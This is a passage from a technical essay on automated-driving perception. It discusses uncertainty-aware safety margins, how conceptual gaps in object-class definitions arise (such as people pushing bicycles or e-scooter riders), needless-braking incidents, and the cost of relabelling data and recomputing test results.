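Suppose a perception system estimates the front car's speed as 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. In an example from a talk by Salay and colleagues, an α of 68% gives a range of 29 to 31 m/s, and 95% gives 28 to 32 m/s. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s², its braking distance is 75 m from 30 m/s and 65 m from 28 m/s. At 95%, the car behind has to leave about 10 m more than if it used the single estimate of 30 m/s.

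Classes work similarly, but a class has no range, so *PURSS* replaces it with a broader class. Czarnecki gives the example of something in the lane ahead that may be a vehicle or a stationary object. The car could follow a vehicle but would have to stop for a stationary object, so if the system can establish only that the lane is obstructed, the car has to be ready to stop. His illustrative requirements allow an error probability of 10⁻⁹ for deciding whether there is an obstruction and 10⁻⁴ for deciding which kind it is. The finer distinction also has to be available only 90% of the time, because the car can drive more cautiously the rest of the time.

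*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) presents the rule as a possible test for perception systems. A tester can check whether the actions allowed for the uncertain description are safe for each exact description it covers.

The method only partly deals with conceptual uncertainty. Suppose the model gives a person pushing a bicycle a probability of 0.7 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "cyclist", as it would after training on the 70/30 labels from the earlier example. With α at 95%, the set includes both classes, and the car plans for both. With α at 68%, the set contains only "pedestrian". If all the labellers had followed reading B, the model could give "cyclist" a probability of 0.99, and the set would contain only "cyclist" at either level. The car would then drive with no extra caution, even though the two engineers still disagreed.

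Salay and colleagues require the model's uncertainty estimates to be calibrated, which means answers given a probability of 0.99 are right 99% of the time. But a team usually checks calibration against its own labels, so a model that follows the wrong reading of the definition can still pass this check. For cases that the gap register lists as undecided, a team could instead include both readings in the set, whatever their probabilities. The model would still have to recognise these cases, and the attribute "with bicycle" could also be used for this.

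Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) also extend RSS in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*. They choose a safety margin so that the probability of needing a larger one stays below a set limit. This suits uncertain measurements, but if a company never chose a reading, nobody can give a probability that it meant reading A.

### Needless braking

A car that plans for more possibilities has fewer actions to choose from. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that more caution may slow the car's progress, and they leave the trade-off to future work. Czarnecki notes that even a car following ordinary RSS drives more conservatively than people do, for example when merging into traffic. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) analyses the rule for following another car and finds that variable and uncertain conditions make it hard to guarantee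 safety without restricting the car too much.

Braking can also injure people. In May 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind. Varghese (2025), in *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles after Amazon's robotaxi unit updates*, reports that the vehicles could brake unexpectedly when cyclists or motorcyclists were near or approaching fast. NHTSA concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users, three of whom were injured. Zoox wrote in its recall notice that its software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard".

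Uber introduced its one-second delay out of the same concern, to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. After removing the delay, it reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing only at speeds up to 25 mph. These cases favour slowing early and gently when an object's class is unsettled, and braking hard only for objects that are about to be in the car's path. In the example with the person 4 m from the lane, easing off at 40 m would give the car time to detect whether they are going to get on the bicycle.

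### Signs of a conceptual gap in field data

Recordings from cars in use can reveal gaps in the definition that the team's earlier searches missed. One sign is that the class assigned to an object keeps changing, but distance, darkness and partial occlusion cause most such changes. The team can therefore limit the search to objects that are close, well lit and fully visible. If the class still changes, and always between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the labellers may have disagreed about the same case. The changes in Tempe would not meet these criteria, because they happened at night and included "vehicle".

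Errors may also cluster on one kind of case. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 objects, including 50 people pushing bicycles, and find 100 errors, 25 of which involve those people. The system is then wrong about half of the people pushing bicycles, compared with 1% of all objects. The cause may be the definition, a shortage of training examples or a weakness in the sensors.

A 2025 recall by Zoox shows why a team has to check whether the definition caused a failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, an e-scooter rider collided with a stopped, empty robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it, and the robotaxi then started to move. Carscoops, a car news site, reports that Zoox's vehicles might not detect people lying in certain spots right next to them when the vehicles are stopped or moving very slowly. The fault depended on where the person lay, which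 suggests a blind spot more than a missing rule, although a definition can easily leave out people lying down, as the example in *DARS* did.

To find the cause of a cluster, the team can ask several reviewers separately what the right class would have been. If they all answer "pedestrian", the rule is probably clear and the model needs better examples or sensors. If they disagree about whether the car made an error, the team has found a conceptual gap. Review teams often settle such disputes in conversation and record only the outcome, which leaves no evidence of the disagreement.

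New kinds of road user also create gaps, as e-scooters did. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*, explain that e-scooter riders look much like pedestrians but move differently and can reach 45 km/h. At that speed, a rider 4 m from the lane reaches it in 0.3 seconds, whereas a pedestrian takes about 3 seconds. They also warn that confusing the two can lead to inappropriate emergency braking and a rear-end collision.

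Their detector first finds people, then widens the box around each one sideways and downwards to include a possible scooter. It correctly classified 60% of pictures in which up to 99% of the person was hidden, compared with 44% for the best earlier method. Two earlier groups had reported over 90% on their own pictures, few or none of which showed hidden riders. A model can therefore probably learn to recognise e-scooter riders in clear views, but only after someone has decided that these riders need their own class.

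A team can look for such newcomers by comparing each object's class with its later movement. Someone classified as a pedestrian who travels at 6 m/s for ten seconds is probably not on foot. The team can also use the search to see whether a rare case is becoming common. Gilroy and colleagues cite a forecast that shared e-scooters will eventually account for 8% to 15% of all trips under five miles, so a register entry that once affected hardly anyone may need a new decision.

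Looking for low confidence scores is much less reliable. If the training labels always called scooter riders pedestrians, the model can give that answer a score of 0.99 every time. Low scores also occur whenever someone is far away or in fog, so searching for low scores would mostly return images in which the person is hard to see. Methods that detect unfamiliar inputs might help with a new kind of vehicle, though in 2019 Czarnecki considered them far from useful in practice. They are less likely to help with a person pushing a bicycle, because the training data may contain thousands of such people with the wrong label.

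### The cost of changing a rule

Once the team has decided how to fill a gap in the definition, it has to correct the existing labels. If a new rule affects 3% of 2 million labels, or 60,000, and a labeller needs 10 seconds for each, the work takes about 167 hours.

- **The team tagged the affected cases:** 60,000 × 10 seconds = about 167 hours.
- **The team didn't tag them and has to check every label:** 2,000,000 × 10 seconds = about 5,556 hours.

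The second figure is 33 times the first because the team spends the extra 5,389 hours finding the affected labels. If partial information lets the team narrow the search to the 10% of labels that mark people near bicycles, it needs about 556 hours.

An attribute that takes one second per label adds about 556 hours of labelling across the dataset. At that rate, it is worth adding if there is more than about a 10% chance that the team will later need it to find these cases. Tags are therefore easier to justify for cases that people already dispute than for everything imaginable. The calculation assumes that labellers apply the tags correctly. If they missed one affected case in ten, 6,000 labels would still follow the old rule after the correction.

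The team should correct the test set first. If it contains 100,000 tagged objects, correcting the 3,000 affected labels takes about 8 hours. The team can then measure how far the existing model departs from the new rule before paying to correct the remaining data.

### Recomputing earlier test results

An error rate measured before the definition changed is based on labels that the team now considers wrong. Suppose the old model followed the old rule on all 3,000 test objects affected by the change and made 1,000 errors on the other 97,000. The retrained model follows the new rule on all the affected objects and also makes 1,000 errors on the rest.

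| Model | Error on old labels | Error on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 1% | 4% |
| Retrained | 4% | 1% |

A company that compared the old model's published 1% with the new model's 1% would conclude that nothing had changed, although the two models disagree on 3% of objects. If it tested the new model on the old labels, it would conclude that retraining had made the model much worse.

The effect on a single class can be larger. If the old test set contained 20,000 pedestrians and the old model classified 200 of them as something else, it missed 1%. Suppose the new rule moves the 3,000 people pushing bicycles from "cyclist" to "pedestrian". The old model still classifies them as cyclists, so it now misses 3,200 of 23,000 pedestrians, or about 14%. The team would have to update any safety case that relied on the 1% figure, along with any limit in its risk budget derived from that figure.

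If the team saved the old model's outputs, it can compare them with the corrected labels without running the model again. The retrained model needs a complete test, because training on the changed labels can alter its outputs for objects that the rule doesn't cover. The team also has to test the planning software with the new classes. If a person with a bicycle was previously classified as "cyclist" and is now classified as "pedestrian", the software will predict walking speed, even for the few who get on and ride away.

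Cars already on the road will keep following the old rule until they receive the new software. Until then, their planning software can allow for both interpretations whenever the model reports a person with a bicycle.
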